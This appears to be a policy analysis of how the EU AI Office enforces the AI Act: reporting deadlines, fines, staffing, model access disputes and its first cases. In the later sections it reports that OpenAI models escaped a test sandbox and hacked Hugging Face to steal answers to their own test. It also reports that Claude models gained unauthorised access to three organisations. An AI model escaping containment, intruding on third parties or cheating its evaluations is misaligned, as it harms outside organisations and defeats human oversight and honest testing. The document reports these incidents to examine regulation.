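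| Update the report | At least every six months while the model is among the company's most capable, with some exceptions | No fixed interval |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Within five days of learning that the model was involved | "Without undue delay" |

The Framework describes how the company handles systemic risk across all its models. It has two deadlines, four weeks after the notification and two weeks before release, and in this case the first falls earlier. The Model Report covers the particular model. It must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which they would no longer be. It must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The 15 business days' grace is for companies that the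 AI Office considers to be acting in good faith, and the interim report must already give the reasons for releasing the model.

A signatory must report an incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within ten days if it leads to a death, and within fifteen days if it seriously harms someone's health, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

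A company subject to Article 55 has to do much of the same work whether or not it signs the code. A non-signatory could even send the AI Office the same documents as a signatory. Both would use EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform, which accepts non-signatories' compliance reports as a separate type of submission. xAI is in the signatory's position. Meta would be in the non-signatory's position if it placed a model covered by Article 55 on the EU market.

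The example also gives some support to CCIA's complaint that signatories are "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". If both companies reported a cybersecurity breach on the sixth day, the signatory would have missed a deadline it had accepted voluntarily. To fault the non-signatory, the AI Office would have to argue that six days was an undue delay.

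## Whether the AI Office can enforce the rules

To enforce the rules, including deadlines for reporting incidents, the AI Office needs legal powers and staff who understand the models. It has had considerable powers since 2 August 2026. The more serious doubts are about its staff and about whether the Act covers models that companies are still testing.

### From a request to a recall

The enforcement powers formally belong to the Commission, and the AI Office exercises them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the law and security site Lawfare, describes them as a sequence of increasingly severe steps.

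| Step | Article | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand technical documentation, training data summaries, model reports and similar material |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code |
| Required measures | 93 | Tell the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit a model's availability on the EU market or have it removed |
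| Fine | 101 | Penalise a breach of the rules or a failure to cooperate at any earlier step |

The office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office. Before demanding access or measures, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. That would fit the office's own guidance, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), which describes technical dialogues with companies as the office's main tool and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue fails.

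The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Press reports often get this ceiling wrong. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives 7 per cent, as does the range of fines in Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The 7 per cent ceiling is in Article 99 and applies to banned practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. Christoph gives too low a ceiling, 1 per cent, for companies that refuse to provide information or access. Article 101 has no such tier, and the newsletter's summary of Christoph's article gives 3 per cent for those failures.

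The Commission is unlikely to fine a company straight away for ignoring a first request. It can send a second, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, by Maximilian Henning. But refusal is an offence in itself, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so the office does not first have to prove that a model is dangerous.

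Recall is the harshest power, but it is not always effective. A company can switch off access to a model that runs on its own servers. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model. Some of the strongest Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, have published weights.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change these powers or their starting date, but it gave the office more to supervise. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office now also enforces the Act's transparency rules and bans for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

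The duties overlap for ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, and the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In an analysis that appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the Commission's platform team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. The omnibus put more companies' products under one regulator, which should make enforcement more consistent, but it also added work for an office that many MEPs already considered too small.

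### Mythos and the limits of asking

In the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos, the Commission began seeking access to the model in April 2026. The office could not yet compel a company to hand over documents or open a model to its evaluators, so it could only ask.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that OpenAI was the first company to offer direct access to its newest model, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Commission called its exchanges with Anthropic constructive but said they had not reached that stage. The Parliament held hearings on 6 May and 14 July, but its committees cannot order a company to give access to a model either.

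Stan reports that the Commission sought access to Mythos for months before an agreement in June. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around that time. That was useful because ENISA can study what the model could do to European computer systems, but ENISA does not judge whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* was still reporting that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

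Anthropic had signed the code, which commits companies to giving independent evaluators access to a model after its release. The AI Office therefore had little it could enforce against Anthropic while Mythos was on restricted release.

Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. This is clearly true of models on the EU market, but less clearly of models that a company keeps to itself or shares with a few partners, because most of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. US export controls might also prevent a company from giving the EU access, even if it wanted to. In August, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that such controls had led to the withdrawal of a model based on Mythos, over concerns about its cyber capabilities.

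Mythos is weak evidence that the office can't enforce the law now, because the office did not have enforcement powers then. It is better evidence of how much the office depended on companies' goodwill, and it helps explain why the Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access to models.

### How many people, and for which work

Reports on the AI Office's size often confuse its total staff with the much smaller group that examines the most capable models.

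| Date | Whole office | Staff on the Act or on model safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the Act | Axel Voss, MEP |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the AI safety unit | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models | The Next Web |
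| September 2026 | Not given | About 40 in the AI safety unit | The New York Times, in Uuk |

The AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but the following June Virkkunen put its staff at "more than 140".

On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. If all 38 were in addition to the 140, the office would now have about 180 people. But 38 is almost exactly the size of the existing safety unit, which The New York Times still put at about 40 two months later. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) may have described an existing team as a new one, or the recruits may have gone elsewhere in the office or not yet started. The safest current figures are more than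 140 people in total and about 40 in the safety unit. The figure of 40 leaves out the compliance unit, which also works on the Act.

Transformer gave several reasons for the slow growth. Recently advertised jobs paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "they don't compete" in AI. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in autumn 2025. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

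Transformer compares the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had about 250 people in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. The institute began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office left for the institute in 2025. The comparison is fair on pay and hiring, but less useful for deciding how many people the office needs, because the institute studies models and has no law to enforce.

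Critics have proposed higher staff numbers. Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In a letter of 18 May 2026, Voss, Benifei and three other MEPs warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping pace with the size and difficulty of its work, according to The Next Web. The letter is unlikely to be a campaign for heavier regulation, because its signatories came from several political groups, including some that often disagree about how strict the Act should be.

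The Commission responds that it has the right people and does not have to do everything itself. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer, though critical, agrees that the unit has attracted some strong researchers, including people from Google and the British institute. The office can call on the Scientific Panel, ENISA and specialist AI safety firms. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints about AI systems and for companies that build on others' models, which could bring it evidence it would struggle to find alone.

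This argument has some merit. Only a few companies make models with systemic risk, and the Act requires those companies to do the testing and write the reports. Forty specialists could read the reports carefully and ask good questions.

Checking whether the reports are true is much harder, and here the critics have the better argument. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA that makes this point. Its signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A small unit could do that for one or two models at a time, perhaps with outside help, but probably not for every developer's latest model.

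### The record since August

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the office its first cases. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to steal the answers to their own test. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

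Officials told Reuters that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Benifei complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". By "we", Benifei may have meant the Parliament, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

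Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. She did not name the companies, but said the Commission had not sent the questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

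Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Boursorama's headline for a story from the news agency AFP, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), linked requests to "dozens" of companies with the summer's incidents. Going by Virkkunen's account, most of those companies were probably asked about copyright, not runaway agents.

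The Commission's tone hardened in September, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) reported this under the headline *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). Regnier was answering a journalist who had asked what the Act allowed, so the remark about recalls was more a reminder of the power than a plan to use it.

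The Commission's demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported them on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission. Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating the two companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on Bertuzzi's reporting.

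In November, Henning reported for Rapporteur that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies and could open formal probes that month, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The "investigation" that Euronews reported in October was therefore still at the first step, a request for information. The Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model.

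Critics consider this too slow. Pieter Haeck and Anne McElvoy quoted Voss in POLITICO as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also argued that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. However, the pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph notes that it opened its first case against a large platform, X, within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, and that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Four months without a fine is little evidence of whether the office is willing to impose one. A better test will be whether it demands access to a model if the companies' answers leave important questions open.

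Politics could also slow enforcement. McNamara told Euronews that the current US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with other EU digital rules. The Commission has to manage trade relations with Washington, so it can't easily ignore that risk.

People also disagree about what a small office should do first. Voss wants it to avoid "niche concerns" and follow the same priorities as the Commission's platform regulators. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against spending all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and said enforcement should not be "headline-driven". Most of the known requests were about copyright, which partly addresses her concern. But none of the questions reported so far is about discrimination, the risk that campaigners fought hardest to keep in the code.

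### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on a legal question that more staff would not settle. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exemption covers them. The New York Times called this a murky area.

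The exemption is a serious obstacle but perhaps not a complete defence. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that wording would lose much of its meaning if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could truthfully reply that it never meant to test anything outside its own environment, but that is also the central point of the complaint.

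The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it should offer less protection if the company had already released the model it was testing. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, which The Next Web described as OpenAI's flagship and which developers were already comparing with rival models that month. If the version in the test was also on sale in the EU, the Commission would have a much stronger case. The Commission declined to say in September which versions were available there.
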